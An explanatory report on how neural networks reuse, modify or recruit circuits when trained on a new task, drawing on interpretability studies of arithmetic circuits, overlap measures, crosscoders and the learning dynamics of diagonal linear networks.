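# When gradient descent reuses existing circuits and when it builds new ones for new tasks

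## What happens inside a network when it learns a second task

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Developers usually train a network more than once. A language model first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, then perhaps to write code or decline certain requests, and each stage starts with the weights from the previous one. When the network learns a new task, it may reuse its existing circuits, alter them, or form new ones in parts of the network that did little before. Which of these happens affects how fast it learns and which earlier abilities it keeps.

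### Weights, gradients and stages of training

An input enters a network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A layer's outputs are called its activations. Activations vary with the input, while weights change only during training.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output lies from the desired output. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. For each weight $w$, calculus gives the slope of the loss $L$, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the weight then moves the other way:

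$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. With a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.05. Each step updates all the weights at once, and the procedure repeats on fresh examples, often millions of times. $L$ measures error only on the current examples, so any protection for skills the network learned earlier has to come from outside the formula.

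Language model pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text, with the next word as the target. Supervised fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The base model is the network before the round of further training being discussed.

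### Features, circuits and the room they take up

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a pattern across many neurons, and the pattern is stronger when the property is more present. In this view, a layer's activations are the sum of its feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

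A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that includes a neuron that detects cars. The neuron takes input from window and wheel features in earlier layers and responds when windows appear towards the top of its patch of the image and wheels towards the bottom. These features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up the circuit. "Component" is a looser word for any part that researchers can test separately, such as a neuron, a block of a layer, or an attention head, which is the unit in a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another.

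In the next layer, the car feature no longer has its own neuron and is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and the term now covers any network that stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the feature directions overlap. This works because cars and dogs seldom need detecting at the same spot. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored only as their difference. A positive number means that the first is present, and a negative number means that the second is. The code fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each appears independently in one input out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs.

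Capacity is how many features and computations a network can hold, given its size and how tightly they are packed. Shi and colleagues count seven different quantities that go by this name, so claims about a network being "full" deserve some care. One useful version applies to a single feature. If $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its allocated capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

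where the sum runs over all features in the layer, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. The two features that share one dimension above score ½ each. Computing takes up more room than storing, too: for some families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to work out the answers than a layer needs to hold them.

### Three ways to learn subtraction

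Suppose a small network can add, and its developers now train it to subtract. Its adding circuit sums each pair of digits and determines whether the pair produces a carry. A carry is certain for 6 + 7, impossible for 2 + 3, and undecided for 5 + 4, where it depends on the digits to the right. The circuit resolves undecided cases by using those digits, which it must do at two places in a row for 555 + 448.

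If the network reused this circuit for subtraction, it might flip the sign of the second number early on, so that the adder receives 62 and −25 instead of 62 and 25. The adder's weights would hardly change, and the only new part would be a small piece that responds to the minus sign. The network would still add as well as before. Switching off the adder would ruin both addition and subtraction.

Modification would mean that training alters the adder. The weights that produced digit sums change until they produce digit differences, and the network may answer 37 when given 62 + 25. In a less harmful case, the altered weights compute both sums and differences, and the operation sign selects between them. This requires training that preserves addition, which subtraction examples alone don't encourage.

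With recruitment, attention heads or neurons that contributed almost nothing to addition start to compute differences. Removing the adder would then leave subtraction intact. The network would also still add correctly after learning subtraction, provided the new circuit stays inactive when the input has a plus sign and the final layers, which both operations need, still process the adder's output correctly.

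The distinction goes back to *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022), which studied a network with two hidden units. The first task makes one unit a specialist and leaves the other nearly inactive. For the second task, the network can re-use the specialist, activate the idle unit, or combine the two. The paper's "re-use" includes cases in which the specialist shifts towards the new task and gets worse at the old one. This report calls those cases modification and reserves "reuse" for cases in which the old unit stays as it was, because the consequences for the first task are so different.

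In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report an experiment very close to the running example. They trained small transformers (the network design behind modern language models) to add almost perfectly, copied the weights into larger, otherwise untrained transformers, and trained those on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one resulting model they traced 96 working nodes, 48 of which they had copied in. A node is roughly one attention head or layer block at one position in the sum. Of the copied nodes, 42 were used for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative one. Nodes that had computed digit sums typically ended up computing sums and both kinds of difference side by side, and nodes that had handled carrying also came to handle borrowing.

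The model relied mostly on the copied circuit for both operations, but only after training had changed that circuit. When Quirke and colleagues restored the copied weights to their original values every 100 steps, accuracy fell. The other 48 nodes came from outside the copied set, which looks like recruitment. This one small arithmetic model thus shows considerable modification, some recruitment, and partial reuse of the old algorithm. It could still add as well as before, but a fifth of the training examples were still additions, and fine-tuning on subtraction alone would be a harsher test. Models that learned both operations together from random weights also ended up with shared nodes. The sharing therefore shows that one set of nodes can serve both operations, but it is weaker evidence that subtraction used those nodes because they already handled addition.

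Evidence from large language models is also mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and that this shared feature plays a causal part in both addition and subtraction. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that the two tasks use mostly separate neurons in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguishes digit-level problems, once for addition and once for subtraction, and compared the top 100 on each list. The lists overlapped by 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues call the two circuits largely distinct, which seems fair, although chance alone would give an overlap of under 1%, since each layer of this model has over 14,000 such neurons. Neither result shows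 how the overlap developed. Addition and subtraction were mixed together in the pretraining data, so none of these models had a complete addition circuit before it first encountered subtraction.

Circuits in production models don't always look like anything a person would design. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. Training on a later task could easily reuse one path and disturb the other.

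### What test scores leave out

Networks with the same score on one task can differ in how quickly they learn the next. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes an experiment on networks that had all learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Depending on the learning rule used, the adding circuit was either concentrated or distributed across the network. Each network then trained on a new operation until it reached 90% accuracy on test examples. Networks with a concentrated circuit needed 640 passes through the data, while those with a distributed circuit needed 1,540, no better than a network trained from scratch. When the new task kept the features of addition and changed only how the last step uses them, such as adding two numbers and then a further 7, neither kind of network was consistently faster than the other. Both learned these tasks 2.3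 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch.

Low scores are also ambiguous, and older research on forgetting is relevant here. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit sums that include a one, then on the sums that include a two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the sums with a one correctly. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate or freezing some of the connections did not solve the problem. This sharp loss of an earlier skill, caused by training on a later one, is called catastrophic forgetting.

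*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting in terms of feature directions. Training on a second task can rotate a feature's direction or change its length. If a feature rotates towards its neighbours, or shrinks while overlapping with them, it loses allocated capacity, and later layers cannot recover the lost distinction between them. A feature can also move while keeping its full capacity. Performance still drops, because later layers read from the feature's old direction, but realigning the readout repairs it.

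*A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the weights forgetting arises. A weight matrix stretches its inputs strongly along a few directions and weakly along most others, and training on earlier tasks helps form the strong ones. Across control, vision and language tasks, the inputs and errors of a new task aligned strongly with these directions before training on it began. When Kallel and colleagues reversed the later changes along these directions, performance on the new task got worse and performance on earlier tasks partly recovered. Changes along the same directions therefore supported the new task and harmed the earlier ones, as one would expect if forgetting often comes from modifying existing circuits.

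Some forgetting partly reverses by itself. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, and then on new people whose details resembled only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined for good. The early updates had shifted all the old representations in the same direction, towards the answers common among the new facts, but had left their positions relative to one another mostly intact. Subtracting this shift removed the collapse. A test when recall was lowest would therefore have wrongly suggested that training had erased the facts.

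### Keeping old abilities while learning new ones

Plasticity is a network's ability to take on new knowledge, and stability is its ability to retain what it has. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) treats conflict between the two as unavoidable in neural networks. It measures plasticity by the network's accuracy on each task just after learning it, and forgetting by the proportion of that accuracy lost after later tasks. Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but no learning. Repeatedly restoring the adders, as Quirke and colleagues did, had a similar but partial effect.

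How much a network forgets when it learns a new task can vary a good deal. When Kallel and colleagues protected the strong weight directions, forgetting fell by more than when they protected an equal number of weak ones, and the networks could still learn new tasks. A network with idle capacity can also lose less of its old skills by recruiting that capacity for the new task.

A firm that fine-tunes a general model on legal documents wants it to stay good at arithmetic, and wants to know beforehand if it won't. The question is harder and more important for a model's values, which are the stable preferences it shows in its choices and judgements across many situations, such as refusing to mislead users on any subject. Developers often train for such preferences and then train the model on something else, such as coding. If the later task reuses whatever underlies the model's honesty, honesty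 should persist. If it modifies that mechanism, honesty may erode even as coding scores improve. If it recruits new circuits, the old preference may survive intact but no longer control the output in settings where those circuits are active. Whether a value depends on anything as well-defined as a circuit for addition is an open question, so the analogy with arithmetic could fail.

Several conditions might predict which outcome occurs, and any of them could have changed what happened to the adder. One is task similarity, the degree to which two tasks need the same features and the same mapping from input to output. Subtraction is closer to addition than French translation is, because it uses the same digits and its borrowing resembles carrying. Spare capacity determines whether the network has idle parts to recruit. The learning rate affects how far the weights move from their old values,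 and therefore whether training mostly reweights existing features (the lazy regime) or reshapes them (the rich regime). The complexity of the new computation matters because flipping a sign requires far less new machinery than long division. The training method may also matter, since imitating written answers and reinforcing a model's own answers can push the same weights in different directions.

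## How to tell a reused circuit from a new one

To find out what predicts reuse, researchers first have to recognise it, which they mostly do by changing something inside a trained network and measuring the effect on its output. Some of the usual tests can make unrelated tasks appear to share a circuit, and others can make an old feature look new.

### Patching, ablation and overlap scores

Activation patching shows which components a model's prediction depends on. Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" and correctly predicts "Anna". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method takes three runs. In the first, the model reads the original prompt and researchers store every activation. In the second, it reads a corrupted prompt that ends "Anna gave a book to", so the right answer becomes "Ben". The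 third repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. If one attention head's corrupted activation makes the model favour "Ben" on the original prompt, the model needed that head. Swapping the head's original activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to bring "Anna" back. The original and corrupted runs can also come from two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version.

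A patched head may affect the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching separates these effects by holding the other later components at their original values, so the change reaches only the components the researchers chose. Researchers usually start with the heads that directly affect the output and work backwards.

Ablation is a blunter method, in which researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measure how far accuracy falls. Ablating single units gives importance scores for the nodes of small networks. Accuracy may fall just because the network has lost a working part, so a good experiment also removes random components of the same number and kind. Accuracy may also stay high when the component did matter, because other attention heads sometimes compensate for a missing one.

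Patching needs a separate run for every component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with up to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks (the groups of neurons that follow each round of attention) and up to 350,208 single neurons. At that scale researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a slope:

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

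Here $a_c$ is the activation of component $c$, $x$ and $x'$ are the original and corrupted prompts, and $M$ is a score such as the log-probability of the right answer. If the swap would raise an activation by 2 and the slope is −0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components. The estimate is poor where the slope at the original prompt is near zero. A common variant, integrated gradients, therefore averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Another variant, relevance patching, computes the slopes with modified rules that treat some internal quantities as constants.

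The highest-scoring parts make up the circuit. To compare circuits $A$ and $B$, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of ten heads with six in common have an overlap score of 6/14, or 0.43, because they contain 14 distinct heads between them, even though each shares 60% of its heads with the other. The score expected by chance also rises with circuit size. Two random selections of a tenth of a network's parts would score about 0.05, and two random selections of a hundredth would score about 0.005.

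### An early case for reuse

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model. The first task uses sentences about names, like the example above. Some heads detect the repeated name, "inhibition heads" then steer later heads away from it, and "mover heads" copy the remaining name. The second task lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Heads again detect a repeated word, in this case the object's name, but a different group then directs the mover heads towards the right colour, which they copy.

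Of the most important heads, 25 served both tasks, four served only the names task and three only the colours task, an overlap of 25/32, or 78%. Other pairs of tasks overlapped less. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event shared 22% of its components with the colours circuit and 17% with the names circuit. A quarter of the circuit for recalling capital cities also appeared in both the colours and names circuits.

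A second experiment gives stronger evidence than the percentage. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours on offer. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The components evidently interact in the same way on a very different prompt. But GPT-2 Medium didn't use the inhibition heads properly on its own, so the intervention shows only that the circuit could serve the second task, not that it did.

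The overlap in heads also shrank in bigger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet half of the top heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on both tasks.

### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A high overlap between two tasks' circuits means little if almost any two tasks would produce it. Li and Subramani checked whether this was the case on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, the names task, a multiple-choice question about coloured objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of the model's parts. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half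 of its prompts. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single neurons.

They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap of task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts it no more than removing some other task's circuit.

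| Parts | Scoring method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that lies in the task circuit | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

At the coarse level, the circuits were stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks. At the neuron level, they were specific except on the names task, where removing the circuit did not reduce accuracy. But few of those neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Sparse features in one of the models behaved much like neurons. Removing only the components exclusive to one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was an exception, since its exclusive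 components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The circuit found for a task depended heavily on the scoring method. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits that integrated gradients alone found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used one method before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could easily report a new circuit in a network that hadn't changed.

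These were small models giving short answers, and larger ones may behave differently.

Much of the coarse overlap comes from MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so these results don't refute their 78% figure, but they show why it should be compared with the overlap on comparison tasks.

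### Same part, different job

Li and Subramani suggest two ways that tasks could share a component without sharing an algorithm. The component may do general work that every task needs, such as turning words into a usable representation. Or, because of superposition, it may hold separate features for separate tasks.

A single head can also carry different content for different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose output resembles the word "cities" when the task is to name a capital, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The researchers also tested directly whether such heads do the same job under different kinds of prompt. On average, 73% of a task's heads of this kind were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. When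 the researchers patched the heads' average activations from either kind of prompt into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", accuracy rose by similar amounts. Activations from a related task did not have the same effect.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (October 2026), Mohapatra and Bassett held the heads and the facts fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt stated three facts and asked about one of them. Adding a vector to the early activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B made both models answer about a different fact, although the written question stayed the same. Two later heads also switched which fact they responded to. In Gemma, the second fact's share of their response rose by 79 and 97 percentage points. The heads' influence on later parts of the model also moved towards the pattern for the other task. Whether this counts as a different role depends on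 how the role is described, since "read whichever fact the task requires" covers both cases.

The opposite mistake is to assume that circuits with different parts use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five small models a copying task and varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for equally common words overlapped by 0.385 across repeated searches, while circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 0.366. Most of the apparent difference was therefore noise from the search. Connections found for only one frequency group helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as their own. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used separate components for two rules.

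*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) similarly reports that searches on different relations returned different heads, but a common component worked across the relations. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) also looks beyond where heads are located, showing that heads common to two languages attend to similar parts of the sentence.

### When overlap predicts success

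Overlap can still track how well models handle a new format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They then compared the top 1% of neurons for each language with the top 1% for digits. Average overlap was also highest for English (0.145), followed by Spanish (0.078) and Italian (0.069), all far above the 0.005 expected by chance.

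Models with more overlap also did better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the Italian result was not statistically significant. A given model almost always failed problems on which it made little use of the digit circuit. Strong use made success more likely but did not guarantee it. This fits the finding that neurons are more task-specific than whole components. But de Varda and colleagues note that they measured common units and did not identify the procedure those units carry out. The model's uncertainty about its next word predicted success about as well in English and better in the other two languages.

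### Crosscoders and features that only look new

After fine-tuning, researchers also want to know which features the base model already had. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models. It reads their activations on the same text and produces a list of feature strengths $f_j$, most of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from those strengths, leaving aside a constant term:

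$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Each entry has one strength but two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base direction has almost no length, researchers label the entry "chat-only", which suggests that fine-tuning created the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that features labelled as new in the chat model are often not new. The original crosscoder method penalises each feature by its activation strength times the summed lengths of its two directions, one for each model. Suppose a feature has size 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and training minimises $(s-d)^2 + 0.8d$ for a feature of size $s$ and a direction of length $d$. The best length is $s - 0.4$, or zero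 if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets zero, so the feature looks new even though the base model already had a weaker version of it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a feature shared by both models into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" copy. It can do this because the sparsity penalty is the same for one entry with two directions of length 1 as for two entries with one such direction each.

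Their first correction, latent scaling, measures how well a supposedly new direction explains the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.3, while a truly new feature would score near zero. Most of the original crosscoder's chat-only entries in Gemma 2 2B failed this kind of test. The second correction, BatchTopK, drops the length penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries, so splitting a feature across entries takes up a place that another feature could use.

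To check the result, Minder and colleagues added chat-specific entries to the base model's activations and ran them through the rest of the chat model. They measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, which compares two models' output probabilities. With BatchTopK, the half of the entries that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap early in a response, and the other half closed 6%.

Narrow fine-tuning creates the reverse problem, because its changes can be so small that a crosscoder uses its limited dictionary for features the two models share and misses the changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) reserve part of the dictionary for the difference between the two models and train it to reproduce that difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also divides the dictionary in advance, into shared features and features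 specific to each model. A feature in the reserved part may not be new, so Kassem and colleagues add the direction they find to the base model's activations. If the fine-tuned behaviour appears, the base model already had the means to produce it.

Even the corrected crosscoders cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for studying a behaviour such as refusal, because training might change only which inputs trigger the existing feature.

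### What a sound claim of reuse has to show

For the network that learns addition and then subtraction, researchers would need to find the adding circuit before subtraction training begins, repeat the search to learn how much the result varies by chance, and then keep that set of parts fixed. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used this design across two tasks in one model. They chose eight heads using prompts made of repeated symbols, then removed the same heads during a task about written reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. A new search on the second task would have looked for whichever heads mattered there, instead of testing the original eight.

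If a model reuses its addition circuit for subtraction, removing that circuit after subtraction training should harm subtraction more than removing random parts does, and more than it harms unrelated skills. Patching should show that the circuit performs the same computation in both tasks. For example, copying a carry signal from an addition into a subtraction should change the answer as predicted. The circuit's weights should also have changed little during subtraction training. If restoring the original weights ruins subtraction, training modified the circuit. Showing that training recruited new parts requires evidence that those parts did little before, and that removing them harms subtraction but leaves addition intact.

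The comparisons by Merullo, by Li and Subramani and by de Varda all used finished models. They can show that two tasks use the same parts, but showing that gradient descent reused an existing circuit requires snapshots from before and after the model learned the second task.

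## Why gradients favour features that already exist

Some networks are small enough to solve by hand, so researchers can track each weight from the first task to the second. In the simplest of these, gradient descent favours existing features because a weight changes faster when the weight next to it is already large.

### One error, two speeds

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input $x_i$ by two weights in turn and adds up the results:

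$$f(x) = \sum_i u_i v_i x_i$$

The first weight, $u_i$, sets how strongly the network represents input $i$, and the second, $v_i$, sets how much the output relies on it. Each input counts as one feature. The network can express nothing that ordinary linear regression can't, but it learns differently. If the target is $y$, the error is $r = y - f(x)$ and the loss is $\tfrac12 r^2$, then the slopes are

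$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = -r\,x_i\,v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = -r\,x_i\,u_i$$

The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. With tiny steps, the product $u_i v_i$, which is the feature's contribution to the output, changes at the rate $r\,x_i\,(u_i^2 + v_i^2)$. A feature therefore learns fast if either weight is large, and barely changes at first if both are near zero. Plain linear regression has one weight per input, and its gradient is $-r\,x_i$, which doesn't favour features that already have large weights.

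Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and the target is 1. The old feature starts with $u = 1$ because pretraining has taught the network to represent it, and with $v = 0$ because the developers have reset its output weight for the new task. The new feature starts with $u = v = 0.01$. Since $u^2 + v^2$ is 1 for the old feature and 0.0002 for the new one, the old feature's contribution initially grows 5,000 times as fast.

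The rest of training also has an exact solution. Let $S$ be the accumulated error, meaning the error added up over training time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Then

$$u_{\text{old}}v_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12 \sinh 2S, \qquad u_{\text{new}}v_{\text{new}} = 0.0001\,e^{2S}$$

Trained alone, the old feature fits the target once $S$ reaches about 0.72. The new feature trained alone fits it only once $S$ reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because both its weights have to grow a hundredfold. When the two train together, the same error drives both, and it falls to zero at an $S$ of about 0.72. By then the old feature contributes 99.96% of the output and the new one 0.04%.

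Both inputs predict the target equally well, so the difference comes entirely from their starting weights, and it shrinks as those weights get closer together. A new feature that started at 0.1 would end up supplying about 4%. This may be one reason the subtraction model described earlier came to use so many nodes from outside its copied adder, since those nodes started from ordinary random weights that were not especially close to zero.

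### When the old feature is useless

Now suppose the old input is 1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, while the new input and the target are always 1. The old input then carries no information about the target. The positive and negative gradients on its output weight cancel across the examples, so the weight stays at zero and $u$ stays at 1. The network learns the new feature exactly as it would without the old one. The loss barely changes for a long time, then drops quickly.

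*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. It divides the units into active ones, which shape the output, and dormant ones, which have a negligible effect on it. Each dormant unit responds only to the error left by the active units. It becomes active when its accumulated "utility", a measure of how well its output matches that error, reaches a threshold. In networks like this one, the threshold is minus the logarithm of the starting size of the unit's weights. The new feature's threshold is about 4.3, at which point it would supply half of the answer. The units that are already active then readjust, and the cycle repeats with the remaining error.

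A partly useful old feature also slows the learning of a new one. Suppose the old features have already cut the error to 0.1, and the new feature could remove the rest. The new feature would need about 35 units of training time to halve the remaining error, compared with 4.6 when the error starts at 1. A network could therefore stop improving noticeably, and its developers could stop training it, well before the new feature appears.

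Something similar happens in classification. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 hidden units that learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first, both coordinates helped separate the classes. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate was sufficient alone, the network ignored the vertical one. Examples that the network already classifies correctly using the feature it learns faster contribute little gradient, which leaves too little for it to learn the slower feature.

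So far the old feature survives because its output weight started at zero. If the network instead keeps its old output weight, a feature that is useless for the new task adds noise to every answer, and training has to suppress it. With $u = v = 1$ at the start, the product falls as $1/(1+2t)$ and both weights shrink together. After 4.5 units of time, the old feature has lost 90% of its contribution, and its first weight has fallen to about 0.32. If training later returned to the old task, it would start from this weaker feature. This is a very small example of forgetting that happens without features competing for space.

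### Lazy and rich training

The starting weights help determine whether a network trains in the lazy regime, where it mostly reweights its features, or in the rich regime, where it reshapes them. If the old feature started at $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, learning would be very lazy, because fitting the target would raise $v$ to about 0.1 and increase $u$ by only 0.005%. When $u$ starts at 1, as in the example, it rises by 27%, so even this case of reuse changes the feature somewhat. Growing a feature from 0.01 to 1 is clearly rich learning. A single network can therefore learn one feature in the lazy regime and another in the rich regime.

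The regime also affects which solution training finds when many would fit. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied diagonal networks with more inputs than examples in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. When all the weights start large, training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution). When they all start tiny, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution). For one example with inputs 1 and 0.8 and a target of 1, the ℓ2 solution uses both inputs, with coefficients of about 0.61 and 0.49. The ℓ1 solution uses only the first input, with a coefficient of 1. Minimising the ℓ1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

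This matters a great deal when few inputs are relevant. If $r$ of $d$ inputs matter, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of $r \log d$ examples to generalise, while the ℓ2 solution needs on the order of $d$. Woodworth and colleagues also found that moderately large starting weights lead very close to the ℓ2 solution, but getting equally close to the ℓ1 solution requires exponentially small starting weights. Practical networks may therefore often operate between these two extremes.

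The balance between the two weights also matters. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), $u^2 + v^2$ determines a diagonal network's regime, so unequal weights push it towards the lazy regime even if their product is zero. An old feature with a reset output weight is the extreme case. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) demonstrate in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the learning rate can also switch a network between regimes.

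### The cost of an old feature and a new one

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived a formula for the preference for existing features. They compared training on two tasks at once with training on one and then the other. Let $a_d$ be the coefficient of feature $d$ on the first task and $b_d$ its coefficient on the second. Their networks have a positive and a negative pathway for each input, so coefficients can have either sign. Pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights and leaves each feature with a first-layer weight of $\sqrt{|a_d|}$. They then reset the output weights to $\gamma$ and train the network until it fits the second task exactly.

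Of all the solutions that fit, fine-tuning finds the one with the lowest total penalty

$$P_{\text{fine-tune}} = \sum_d \left(|a_d| + \gamma^2\right)\, q\!\left(\frac{2b_d}{|a_d|+\gamma^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

This penalty comes from the training dynamics, not from a term added to the loss. Its slope with respect to $b_d$ is $2\operatorname{arcsinh}\big(b_d/(|a_d|+\gamma^2)\big)$, exactly four times the accumulated error that training needs to build that coefficient, so coefficients that take longer to grow are penalised more heavily.

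For joint training, the corresponding penalty is

$$P_{\text{joint}} = 2\sum_d \sqrt{a_d^2 + b_d^2}$$

This claim has a weaker basis because Lippl and Lindsey assumed that joint training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That assumption holds exactly for a two-layer diagonal network with one output and tiny starting weights, but it is only a rule of thumb for two outputs.

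When a feature's old coefficient $a_d$ is much larger than the coefficient $b_d$ that the new task needs, the part of either penalty due to the new task approaches $b_d^2/|a_d|$, a weighted ℓ2 penalty that favours the features with the largest old coefficients. When the feature is new, both penalties become proportional to $|b_d|$, as in ℓ1, so the network tends to add few new features. The factor multiplying $|b_d|$ is 2 for joint training. For fine-tuning it grows with the logarithm of $1/(|a_d| + \gamma^2)$ and is usually larger, so fine-tuning in these networks is more strongly biased towards reuse.

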